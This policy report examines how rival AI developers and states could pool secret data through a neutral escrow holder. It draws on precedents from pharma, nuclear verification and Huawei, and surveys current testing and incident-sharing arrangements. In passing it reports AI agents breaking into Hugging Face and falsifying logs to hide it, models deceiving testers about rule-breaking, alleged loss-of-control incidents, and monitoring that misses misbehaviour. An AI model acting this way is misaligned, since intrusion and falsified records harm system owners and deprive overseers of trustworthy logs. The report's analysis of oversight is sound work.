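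The companies even had to hide which of their compounds resembled a competitor's. *Splitting chemical structure data sets for federated privacy-preserving machine learning* explains why this complicated the project. A model looks better than it is if the test set contains near copies of compounds in its training data. Many methods of preventing this begin by comparing every compound with every other, which the companies could not allow. A and B would have a similar problem if they wanted to check whether B's secret test questions resembled anything in A's training data.

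All ten companies gained, but only modestly. The project measured improvement as a share of the distance to a perfect score. If a company's own model scores s and the joint model scores t, on a scale where 1 is perfect, the improvement is:

(t − s)/(1 − s)

This came to 4% for models that sort compounds into categories, such as active and inactive, and 2% for models that predict a quantity. The companies' own sorting models already scored between 0.6 and 0.8. A model that scored 0.7 alone would therefore have risen to about 0.712. The joint models did more to widen the range of compounds for which a company could make confident predictions, with a median improvement of 12%.

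These gains may still be worthwhile in an industry where a single failed drug is very expensive, and companies are still trying the method. *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data* describes how Eli Lilly lets other companies use some of its models in return for training the models on those companies' data. Five companies are also running a pilot for biological drugs, such as antibodies.

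Drug companies still protect some data much more than other data. According to *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop*, many won't share their collections of compounds, even the compounds that failed. Yet *A Simple Framework for Collaborative Development of Predictive Models* reports that companies in the European project eTRANSAFE shared information from more than 10,000 drug-safety studies. If AI developers behave similarly, they will be more willing to pool evidence of harm than the methods behind their products.

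MELLODDY's results also suggest that A and B should estimate the benefit of a pool before building it. Ten large companies with billions of measurements got only a small improvement because each already had a good model. Two frontier developers that have read the same papers and collected much of the same web data could gain even less.

### The test-ban centre: show everyone everything

Rival states have tried sharing all of the data and sharing almost none. The International Data Centre in Vienna, part of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), shares all its data with the organization's members. It collects readings from more than 300 monitoring facilities around the world, which detect signs of an explosion such as shock waves and radioactive particles.

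The states own the data. CTBTO's *International Data Centre* says each has a right to all of it, raw and analysed, and makes its own final judgement about whether an event was a nuclear test. Outside researchers sign a contract, receive only the data they need and may publish their findings but not the raw readings, according to CTBTO.

The network detected all six nuclear tests that North Korea announced between 2006 and 2017. Its weaknesses are mostly political. Although 187 states have signed the treaty, it has not entered into force, so the data centre still runs provisionally (CTBTO, 2025). Until the treaty enters into force, the organisation can't send inspectors to a suspicious site. The monitoring stations also depend on the states that host them. After a deadly explosion at a Russian missile-testing site in August 2019, several Russian stations that detect radioactive particles stopped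 sending data.

This openness is possible because a shock wave shows that a bomb went off but reveals little about how to build one. One type of deposit from A and B, the fingerprints of training records, has the same property. E could give both sides the complete list of fingerprints as soon as it arrives, so neither would have to trust E to keep it unaltered. The records themselves would still need a clean room.

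### Warheads: one light, red or green

Inspecting a warhead is much harder. The radiation an inspector would measure to confirm that a closed container holds a nuclear weapon also carries information about the weapon's design.

From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on ways to check containers of plutonium without revealing secret measurements, in a project called the Trilateral Initiative. They put an information barrier, made of hardware and software, between the detector and the inspector. It compared the measurements with agreed thresholds and showed the inspector only a red or green light. For example, it could check that a container held more than an agreed mass of plutonium, and that the plutonium had no more than one part plutonium-240 to ten parts plutonium-239, which indicates weapons-grade material.

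The three parties demonstrated prototypes, but the United States and Russia never put the system into regular use. In 2007 Britain and Norway began working on similar equipment. Norway has no nuclear weapons, so the two countries practised with radioactive cobalt instead of plutonium. This let both of them examine everything freely.

Both sides have to trust the box. The host worries that it will leak the measurement, and the inspector worries that the host has rigged it to show green. One remedy is to build several identical boxes and let the inspector pick one to use and another to take apart. A and B could do this with the computers in a mutually trusted data centre, although a modern AI chip, with billions of transistors, is far harder to check than a simple radiation counter.

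The barrier is the closest precedent for a clean room that gives B a yes or no, but it also shows that a yes may prove little. A plain lump of plutonium of the right mass and quality would pass both of these tests, even though it isn't a warhead. Similarly, a model could pass every agreed safety test and still be dangerous in a way that no test covers. A yes or no works much better for rules about the size of a training run, since chip-hours are a single quantity with an obvious threshold.

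### Huawei: opening the code didn't settle the argument

Britain's arrangement with Huawei involved a deposit much more like A's. British phone companies wanted to use the Chinese company's equipment, but the government worried that it might contain hidden weaknesses. In 2010 Huawei opened a centre in Banbury where staff with British security clearance could examine its source code. Huawei owned the centre and paid for it. From 2014 an oversight board led by a senior British cyber-security official checked the centre's work and published a report each year.

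In 2019 the board reported that the centre had found serious and systematic faults in Huawei's software engineering, and said that it could give only limited assurance about the risks to British networks. Officials blamed poor engineering and did not believe that the Chinese state had caused the faults. The centre had also struggled for years to confirm that the code it examined was the code running in the networks, because Huawei's process for turning source code into a finished program didn't reliably give the same result twice.

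In July 2020 Britain banned purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment from the end of that year and told phone companies to remove what they already had by 2027. The immediate reason was American sanctions that restricted Huawei's access to chips, and the inspectors had no control over those sanctions.

This precedent is discouraging for A, because Huawei showed its code to a foreign government, received years of public criticism and still lost the market. The centre is better evidence for B that inspection works, because its reports embarrassed Huawei even though Huawei owned it. Cleared staff and an outside board seem to have mattered more than who funded the centre.

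E should find it easier than Huawei's inspectors did to confirm that the version it examined is the one in use, because it can compare the fingerprints of the two model files.

### Which conditions would hold for AI?

These arrangements worked best with narrow data. An orbit takes a few numbers to describe, and a warhead barrier checks a handful of thresholds. Huawei's centre, by contrast, had to understand huge amounts of changing code and could never say it had finished. Among A's possible deposits, chip-hours and fingerprints are narrow, and an incident report can be if both sides use the same form. Training records and weights are broad, so E should turn them into a few specific answers inside the clean room instead of trying to judge them as a whole.

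An answer can be narrow without being an average. ASIAS releases averages because airlines mainly want to know how they compare with the industry, and 44 members are enough to hide any one member's figure. With only A and B in the pool, each could work out the other's figure from the average, as in the incident count. The satellite pool is a better model for two parties, because its warnings concern two particular satellites but contain only what the operators need to avoid a collision.

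A shared fear of accidents matters just as much. Air crashes help no airline because they frighten passengers away from flying in general, and debris in orbit can hit anyone's satellite. Some AI dangers are also shared, such as a model escaping its developer's control or helping someone start a pandemic. But if one developer's model gives a customer disastrous advice, the customer may switch to a rival's. Rival states could be even less sympathetic to each other's setbacks.

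Competitors can also pool data against a common threat. According to MITRE, the US health department used the ASIAS model in 2012 to set up a partnership in which private insurers and public agencies pool data to find fraud. The AI equivalent would be a pool of records of attacks by criminals who target both A's and B's models.

The escrow's purpose matters most in deciding whether to protect contributors from punishment. ASIAS's first principle is that nobody may use its information punitively. That suits an incident pool, and A and B could adopt the FAA's rule almost unchanged, including the exception for deliberate acts. It can't work for verification, because B wants A's records so that it can respond if A has broken the agreement. If incident reports and verification records went to the same office, A would have to assume that any honest report might become evidence against it. Two separate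 agents, or at least two sets of staff with no access to each other's files, would be safer.

The holder must also have no stake in the competition. MITRE doesn't fly or sell planes, and the satellite operators hired a contractor with no fleet of its own. But MITRE is an American organisation with close ties to the US government, which is fine for American airlines but would rule it out for a Chinese developer. The test-ban organisation avoids that problem because it belongs to all its members, though creating it required negotiating a treaty.

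Many deposits in the satellite and test-ban pools can also be checked against outside evidence, a condition that AI rivals would find hard to meet. The Space Data Association compares its members' orbits with each other and with government tracking, so a false position would probably show up. An earthquake or explosion registers at many stations, so one country can't easily hide it by tampering with its own. Power use and chip purchases give B some outside evidence about A's large training runs, but B has no similar check on incidents inside A's laboratory. If A leaves its worst incident out of its deposit, B may never know.

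An algorithmic insight fails nearly all of these conditions. Outsiders can't easily see it, A isn't harmed if B lacks it, and it is valuable because B doesn't have it. Of the six cases, only MELLODDY involved an asset of that kind, and there the companies could improve a joint model without learning one another's compounds. That isn't possible with a training method if B has to know the method to benefit from it. A and B therefore have good precedents for pooling incident reports and for checking a few agreed facts about a training run, but none for pooling the methods that keep them ahead.

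## What do AI developers and governments already share, and through whom?

As of December 2026, no known arrangement between frontier developers or rival states combines a deposit, a neutral holder and agreed release rules. Several arrangements include part of this combination, and some are only a few months old.

### Between companies

The Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded in 2023, comes closest to a standing pool of shared information. Its members agreed in 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. In April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company announced that they would also use the forum to counter Chinese distillation of their models, according to FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), a policy brief from a Washington think tank.

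Pooling this information can help developers detect misuse sooner. Suppose a group opens hundreds of accounts with developer A and asks questions designed to collect training data. A notices the pattern and closes the accounts, so the group opens new ones with developer B. If A has shared the pattern, B can recognise it on the first day instead of after a month.

A gives up very little by sending that warning, because it describes an attacker and not A's own methods. The Forum so far fits the pattern of the earlier pools, in which competitors shared most readily against a common threat. But it doesn't work well as an escrow, because B has to read a warning to act on it, so nothing stays sealed. The Forum may be neutral between its members, as the satellite operators' association is, but a Chinese developer would be very unlikely to accept it as an agent, because part of its job is to catch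 Chinese developers.

In July 2025 the US government proposed an information-sharing centre for AI threats under the Department of Homeland Security. In February 2026 an official at the country's cybersecurity agency said there was no timeline for setting it up. FDD argues that companies remain cautious about sharing information, partly because they fear competition law.

Some cooperation goes beyond distillation. In September 2026 OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Google DeepMind and Anthropic on safety for several weeks. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*, reports that Lehane compared this to aviation, where competitors have worked together on safety for decades, and thought the work too important to wait for a proposed antitrust exemption. Airlines, however, have an outside body that holds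 their data and a board that approves each analysis, and the three AI companies have so far announced neither.

### Testing each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic also directly ran their own safety tests on each other's publicly available models, and both then published their findings. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* lists some of the behaviors Anthropic looked for in OpenAI's models, including flattery of users, attempts at self-preservation and willingness to help people cause harm. According to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up For Research On Hallucinations, Jailbreaking*, the companies wanted to find problems that their own tests had missed.

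OpenAI and Anthropic each kept their model on their own computers and gave the other company access through an API, which lets outside software send questions to a model and receive its answers. *OpenAI and Anthropic Share Models for Joint AI Safety Testing* reports that some of the shared versions had fewer safeguards than the public ones. Such versions help testers learn what a model would do if its safeguards failed, which ordinary users mostly don't see.

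Mint reports that, in the exercise, Anthropic's models were more likely to deceive testers by denying that they had broken a rule, and OpenAI's were more likely to help with requests that could cause real harm. A company that tests only its own models might consider either behavior normal.

Anthropic and OpenAI did this without a deposit or an escrow agent, though. Anthropic's weights were safe from OpenAI because they never left Anthropic, but each company could have trained its next model on the other's questions or used the other's answers for distillation. Two companies on reasonably good terms can accept both risks for one summer.

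Discussions of a more formal version reached the stage of involving lawyers. On 21 September 2026, *The Information*, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had discussed a legally binding agreement to stress-test each other's models. According to Wallstreetcn's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a short Chinese summary of the report, each company would get API access to the other's commercial models, but not to unreleased ones, and both would promise not to keep the other's test data.

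Accounts differ on whether the talks were still going on. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) and Mint both describe negotiations as under way. But the original headline, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*, is in the past tense, and the article's opening places the talks before the summer's security incidents. Three days later, *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) relayed a podcast's summary that the companies had abandoned the deal at the contract stage "for unknown reasons". This account is third-hand, but it fits the headline better than ongoing negotiations do. Neither company appears to have announced a signed agreement since, so the deal probably fell through.

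Its terms are still a useful guide to what two rivals were prepared to consider. The promise not to keep data addresses the copy problem only by contract, since OpenAI would have no technical way to check that Anthropic had deleted OpenAI's answers. Because the terms cover only commercial models, a warning would come after the public already had the model. An enclave could help with both problems. It could delete the answers itself, and A might let it test an unreleased model if B would see only the scores.

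Ehsan describes another difficulty that an enclave would not address. If B warns A about a fault and A releases the model anyway, the warning becomes evidence in any later lawsuit. A company that agrees to be tested therefore takes on a risk that a competitor can avoid by refusing. This risk may not have contributed to the deal's failure, but it would be the same if the warning came from E.

### Outside assessors

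Developers have recently been more willing to open up to independent researchers than to each other. In July 2026 AI agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Under pressure after this and other incidents, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups that autumn. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each will do:

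- Apollo Research will examine whether selected models, including some unreleased ones, could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice. It can see training data, behaviour that OpenAI's systems have flagged, and records of how OpenAI intervened.
- METR will assess alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward.
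- Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI carries out after the main training.
- Goodfire will analyse models while they are training. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, but it will also publish findings.

Depending on the task, the assessors can use saved copies of a model, source code, training and test data, and monitoring systems, and can question the engineers responsible. This is nearly everything A would have to show E to verify an agreement. A developer has agreed to let outsiders read some of the training code it would never give a rival, provided they work inside the company.

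Unlike in escrow, OpenAI keeps everything. An assessor who sees a saved model in November can't prove in March that OpenAI is showing it the same file, unless the assessor took a fingerprint the first time. OpenAI also provides access according to what it says each evaluation needs. This is reasonable when both sides want to find faults, but it would be a poor way to check whether A had hidden a forbidden training run, because A would leave out the run's records.

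This kind of access could matter most when a company can't publish all its evidence. For example, company A might publish a report arguing that its monitoring would catch a misbehaving model, but leave out some examples because they would reveal too much. An assessor who sees those examples might conclude that the monitoring is weaker than the report suggests.

Someone who read only the public report would then be too confident in the monitoring. The assessor could correct that without publishing the examples, and B would want much the same service from E.

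B would still have to trust the assessor, because the verdict would be an expert judgement about a complicated system and nobody outside could repeat the reasoning without the missing examples. The verdict would resemble the reports from Huawei's centre in Britain more than the red or green light on a warhead detector. This arrangement works if B respects the assessor's judgement, but a rival state might not.

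An assessor that worked for several developers would be in a position similar to E's. It could notice, for example, that two companies' monitoring misses the same kind of behaviour. But the agreements OpenAI has announced concern its own systems, and nothing public suggests that an assessor may compare two companies' secret material or tell one what it learned from the other. A shared assessor becomes an escrow agent only if both companies agree on which comparisons it can make and who receives the results.

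More assessors should arrive soon. On 29 September 2026 six companies, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, signed an accord on AI safety with the White House. It contained four commitments and no dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the companies agreed on deadlines in early December:

| Deadline | What each company has promised |
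|---|---|
| End of 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| End of 2026 | Take on an auditor from outside the company |
| End of 2026 | Publish a schedule for building technical safeguards |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt basic in-house rules that the safeguards must meet |
| End of January 2027 | Try to have a committee of independent directors check its progress |

The commitments are voluntary and set no deadline for finishing the audits. A company could therefore meet its commitment by signing a contract on 30 December and still have no completed audit by the summer. Six developers with outside auditors would still be a useful starting point for an escrow, because each would already have worked out how to let an outsider see sensitive material. OpenAI describes its agreements with the four assessors as part of meeting its commitments under the accord.

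### Testing by governments

The US government has tested developers' models for longer. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to new models before and after release, according to SC Magazine's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST's AI Safety Institute*. The Trump administration has since renamed the institute, which is part of the Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

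Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to let CAISI test their models, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their earlier deals. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, some of them on unreleased models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. CAISI mainly tests whether models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. The government has secret knowledge of these subjects, so it can ask questions that a company couldn't write.

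CAISI therefore already tests models that competitors can't see, which is one thing A and B would want from E. Five rival companies all accept it as a tester, but they don't routinely receive each other's results through it. The agreements are a way for the companies to inform the government.

CAISI's neutrality also has limits. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk two months before the new agreements, so one part of the government was in a bitter dispute with a company that another part was testing. CAISI's previous director, a former Anthropic researcher, lost the job after four days, reportedly because White House officials worried about ties to the company. CAISI also had no permanent basis in law. American companies may accept these problems because they have to deal with their own government anyway, a reason that doesn't apply to Chinese companies.

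Allied governments have begun to test AI models together. Silicon UK's *OpenAI, Anthropic To Share AI Models With US Government* reports that Britain and the United States agreed in April 2024 that their institutes would work jointly on research, safety evaluations and guidance. A wider network of national institutes, which began work in November 2024, has also run joint exercises. The first used Llama 3.1, whose weights Meta had already published, so each institute could run the model on its own computers and compare results without putting any developer's secrets at risk.

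The joint exercises are therefore good practice for agreeing on how to run a test and read its results, which rivals would also have to do. They are much weaker evidence about sharing secrets, and China was not a founding member of the network. The double-blind trials with Google and Anthropic are a better guide to how a foreign institute might test a model it isn't allowed to see.

### The United States and China

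The US and Chinese governments made their first formal arrangement for AI incidents in September 2026. US documents on it use the term "super intelligence", or SI. This is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the term does not limit the agreement to machines far more intelligent than people. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two sides' statements, which are nearly identical apart from that term. Both describe a dialogue on risks and benefits, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents.

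The dialogue is part of the two countries' trade talks. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* reports that Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent lead the dialogue and held the first session in September. The American side has clear limits on what it will offer. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that Trump told reporters after the summit that the United States was at least a year ahead and added, "I'm not looking to open it up".

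A warning about an accident doesn't have to reveal much. Experts who spoke to the American broadcaster VOA suggested that the two governments might use the channel to report an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country, or an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, pointed out that each government would first need to require its own companies to report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other.

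A warning therefore has to pass through both A and A's government before it reaches B's government. If A reports 80% of its serious incidents to its own government, which passes on half of those, B's government would hear about only 40%, and probably not the most embarrassing ones. If two developers deposited reports directly with E, they would remove one of those steps.

The Chinese side seems to have thought about the same gaps. Yuyuan Tantian, a Chinese state-media account, set out a possible agenda for the US-China AI dialogue in November in *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. The two sides would first have to agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, then on which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to include and what happens if one side fails to report. These are effectively release conditions, and a finished version could serve almost unchanged as the rules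 for an incident escrow.

### What came out of the November meetings

Before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said the United States expected to exchange good practice on pre-release testing of advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough.

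The most specific result concerned the armed forces. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports Bessent saying the leaders agreed that no major military operation should begin without a person involved. No written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would check it. Trump also said both leaders liked the idea of minimal safeguards. When a reporter asked what those might be, he said they hadn't discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

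UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the two sides had confirmed their next working-level AI dialogue for 27 November. By early December neither government appeared to have published any results, and it is unclear whether the session took place. The leaders have agreed to an incident channel, but it may not have an office or staff yet. Shortly before the summit, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) observed that no public statement covered who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

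Even with a working channel, governments would struggle to show each other that an incident was an accident, and an escrow could help with this. The Straits Times quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who asks how either government could assure the other that an incident caused by AI agents was not a deliberate attack. Suppose country A's AI agents break into a power company in country B, and A's government calls to say that it was an accident. The call would prove very little, because B's government would expect to hear the same thing after a deliberate attack.

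Sealed records would give A evidence to show. If A had sent E a fingerprint of its agents' instructions and activity logs every hour, E could open that day's logs and check whether anyone had told the agents to attack. But the logs have to be accurate when A makes them. The agents that broke into Hugging Face falsified logs to try to hide their actions, according to Reuters reporting cited by VOA. The fingerprint of a false log would still match, so a system that the agents can't alter would have to write the records.

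Even then, E might need days to examine the logs, while the two governments would want to talk within minutes. The channel and the sealed record would work best together, because a call could give E time to establish from the record what happened. Triolo told VOA that whether the channel survives tense periods would depend on how it protects sensitive information, which is another reason to keep the logs out of the call.

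### Which parts of an escrow exist

| What an escrow would do | Closest arrangement in December 2026 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Let a go-between examine secrets and report a conclusion | OpenAI's four assessors; CAISI's tests | Rules that a rival has agreed to, and a way to check that the evidence is complete |
| Run B's secret questions on A's secret model | The double-blind trial with Google DeepMind | Regular use, large models and a host that isn't the company under test |
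| Pool warnings about a common threat | The Frontier Model Forum | Members from rival states |
| Tell a rival state about an accident | The US-China incident channel | A public definition of an incident, known staff and any proof of what happened |
| Fix records now and open them in a dispute | None in regular use between rivals | Regular deposits of fingerprints, and an agent with the power to demand the files |
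| Hold material and release it when a condition is met | Commercial escrow between suppliers and customers | A condition that two AI rivals accept |
| Compare two developers' secrets | None known at frontier developers | Permission from both, and agreed limits on the answer |

The existing functions mostly rely on consent at the time. A developer shows someone something and decides later whether to do it again. These functions lack a way to bind A in advance, so that E can open a record or pass on an answer even when A would rather it didn't. This binding commitment is also the hardest part to negotiate, because it has no disadvantage for A while everything is going well but a serious one when something goes wrong.

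The lack of sealed records looks like the easiest gap to narrow. An assessor that already has access to saved models could keep a fingerprint of each one it examines, at almost no cost and without learning anything new. In a later dispute, the assessor could at least confirm whether the company had presented the same files. Keeping fingerprints would be useful at OpenAI even if no rival joined, and the auditors that six companies have promised to hire could include it in their contracts. For this to become an escrow, the company would also have to promise to keep the files and to open them at someone else's request.

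The sharing of incident reports is less developed than the number of announcements suggests. California's lawsuit against OpenAI alleges 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, ITPro reports, so there would be plenty to share. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has backed a formal process for disclosing significant incidents to the government, according to Mint. But a report to the government doesn't automatically reach other developers, and no publicly known service would match similar failures at two developers and warn them both.

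## Who could hold the deposits, and who would watch the holder?

Almost any honest organisation could keep a list of fingerprints. Holding the key to A's weights, or running a clean room that contains both developers' secrets, demands much more. E would have to be independent of A and B, and skilled enough to notice when an answer about a model gives away a training method. It would have to keep out spies from several countries, including A's and B's. It would need funding that neither side could cut off when annoyed. It would also need the power to refuse either side, for example when A wants a deposit back early or B wants to see more than the rules allow.

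Independence and steady funding are hard to combine, because the obvious source of money is the depositors. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their securities, so a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) cite this example in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, and would instead make AI companies pay fees into a common fund. A separate administrator would choose and pay the evaluators, and would keep a reserve for repeat tests that no funder could veto.

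Nobody can force two rival states to pay, as a law can force companies to, but the states could pay in advance. Meta did this for its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts. It put $130 million for six years into a trust and can't take the money back, though the board still depends on Meta to top up the trust. If E cost $50 million a year and each government paid half of the first five years' costs at the start, a government that walked out after two years would leave E with enough money for another three.

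It is also hard to find people who are both skilled and independent. Kalkar and colleagues note that there are few qualified evaluators and that many share friends, former employers and opinions with the staff of the companies they test. As a compromise, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes barring lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company and requiring everyone else on the audit to disclose theirs. E would need a stricter rule, because an employee who left to work for B would take A's secrets along. Banning employees from working for either depositor for several years after leaving E would help, but it would make hiring even harder.

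### Six candidates

| Candidate | Independence | Skill | Security against spies | Funding | Power to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry body | Weak, since depositors run it | Good | Depends on its contractor | Members' fees | Weak |
| Non-profit evaluator | Fairly good | Good, but few staff | Probably too weak today | Donors | Good against companies, weak against its own government |
| National AI institute | Good towards companies, poor towards its own state | Good in Britain | Probably the best available now | One government's budget | Weak against its own government |
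| Centre in a third country | Good if the country stays out of the race | Would have to recruit | Varies by country | One host, or both rivals | Vulnerable to pressure from larger states |
| New international agency | Good | Slow to build | Hard with staff from many states | Members' contributions | Good if a treaty grants it |
| Site that both rivals staff | Balanced, but not independent | Good | Each side guards against the other | Both must keep paying | Poor if either side can block |

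An industry body could probably start soonest, because members of the Frontier Model Forum already exchange warnings. But Kalkar and colleagues would bar companies from running even the fund that pays evaluators, and under this option companies would run E itself. The satellite operators reduced this problem by hiring a contractor to hold their data. A similar arrangement might be enough for incident reports from companies in one country, but a rival state would have little reason to join.

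METR has unusually good finances for a non-profit evaluator. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. It takes no money from AI companies and no donations from frontier developers' employees, although it relies on a lot of free model use. It is shorter of staff than of money. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that its chief executive, Beth Barnes, has struggled to hire enough researchers.

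METR's terms at Anthropic, where its researchers already work, are an example of a limited power to refuse. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic can't block METR's reports but can ask it to remove a few kinds of information, such as details of a model's architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. E could use the same rule, which would let A protect an algorithmic insight without hiding that something was missing.

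National institutes differ greatly in funding. Britain's AI Security Institute has about £66 million a year and its American counterpart has $10 million, according to Mint's *AI oversight*. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) puts the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one, while Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says the British institute has almost six times as much money. A loan probably explains most of the difference between these ratios. Transformer counts $15 million for the American institute this year, including half of a two-year, $10 million loan. At about $1.33 to the pound, the British budget is $88 million, which is 8.8 times $10 million and 5.9 times $15 million.

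The British institute has roughly 100 employees, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, and more than three times the American institute's staff, according to Transformer. Its lead is likely to grow. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported that Britain promised it another £120 million in October. The American institute has received $10 million a year for three years. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsored a bill to give it $20 million a year, thinks it needs closer to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

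More money wouldn't make the American institute independent. The institute, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), has no permanent head. Transformer reports that in June the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments of models. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had recently asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to a White House office. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior officials would move there. A Chinese developer would have to assume that anything it gave CAISSI could reach the president's advisers.

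Britain's institute would be unacceptable to China because some of its staff came from British intelligence agencies and it works with the country's national security bodies. Those ties probably do make it better at keeping secrets. Governments can come to depend on developers too. OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies have promised a separate British biosecurity laboratory £200 million in credits for using their models, according to TechRadar's *The UK government wants to invest £100 million in a ‘world first’ AI Biosecurity Lab*. If E relied on such credits, A could hurt it by withdrawing them.

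A third country might look more neutral. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) argue that mid-sized "bridge powers" with strong courts and data protection could act as trusted brokers, though they mean brokers for businesses that want reliable AI. They also note that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, so a centre elsewhere could plausibly find skilled staff.

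But their main proposal is for these countries to build frontier models together. A country that joined would become a competitor with a reason to read the deposits. A country that stayed out might depend on American or Chinese AI, and Abecassis and colleagues warn that the supplier could threaten to cut it off. The host should therefore be a country that isn't building frontier models and could manage without American or Chinese AI.

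A new international agency would have the clearest claim to neutrality, especially if a treaty gave it legal immunity, but it would take years to build. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency didn't have its standard inspection agreement until thirteen years after its founding. It also notes that American drug companies lobbied in the 1990s against inspections under the treaty banning biological weapons, because they feared losing trade secrets. AI companies could do the same. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* includes criminal penalties for staff who leak, but it has the United States and China each run their own verification, so neither has to rely entirely on a shared body.

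If A's and B's governments staffed the site jointly, they wouldn't have to find a neutral party. Each would send guards and engineers, and each would watch the other. Putting the site far from military bases, as Scher and Thiergart recommend for AI data centres generally, would make both governments more willing to let foreign inspectors in. If every answer needed both teams' approval, the arrangement could deadlock, because A could block an answer showing that it had cheated. To prevent this, the teams should approve the program and the building beforehand, and the program should then release its answers automatically.

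For rival states, a joint site running a few fixed checks seems the most realistic choice, perhaps with engineers from a third country to settle disputes about the equipment. For two companies under the same government, a non-profit evaluator with much better security would be simpler.

### FrontierMath: what a funding contract can do to neutrality

Epoch AI is a non-profit research group that builds tests for AI models. In November 2024 it announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Developers could spoil such a test by training on the answers, so the mathematicians who wrote the problems had to sign confidentiality agreements and avoid discussing their work by email. Many assumed that no AI company would see it.

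On 20 December OpenAI announced its o3 model, which scored just over 25% on FrontierMath, where other leading models had scored under 2%. Epoch AI revised its paper that day to thank OpenAI for its support. In January 2025 a contractor complained in a LessWrong post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that contributors had not known about the funding. Fortune (2025) reported that Epoch AI's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised and said the contract had prevented earlier disclosure.

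Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* gave the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It could see all the problems and solutions, except the solutions to a final set of 50. Epoch AI could test any company's model and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's permission to show the problems to anyone else or to reveal OpenAI's involvement. OpenAI's promise not to train on the material was only verbal. Epoch AI was still preparing the 50 held-back problems, so it could not yet check the o3 score independently.

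There is no good evidence that OpenAI trained on the answers. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* compares a later model's scores on problems whose solutions OpenAI had and on problems Epoch held back. On the main set, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the first group and 42% of the held-back problems. On the hardest set, it solved 25% of the first group and 55% of the held-back problems. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the held-back groups contained only 53 and 20 problems, so the comparison could easily miss a small advantage.

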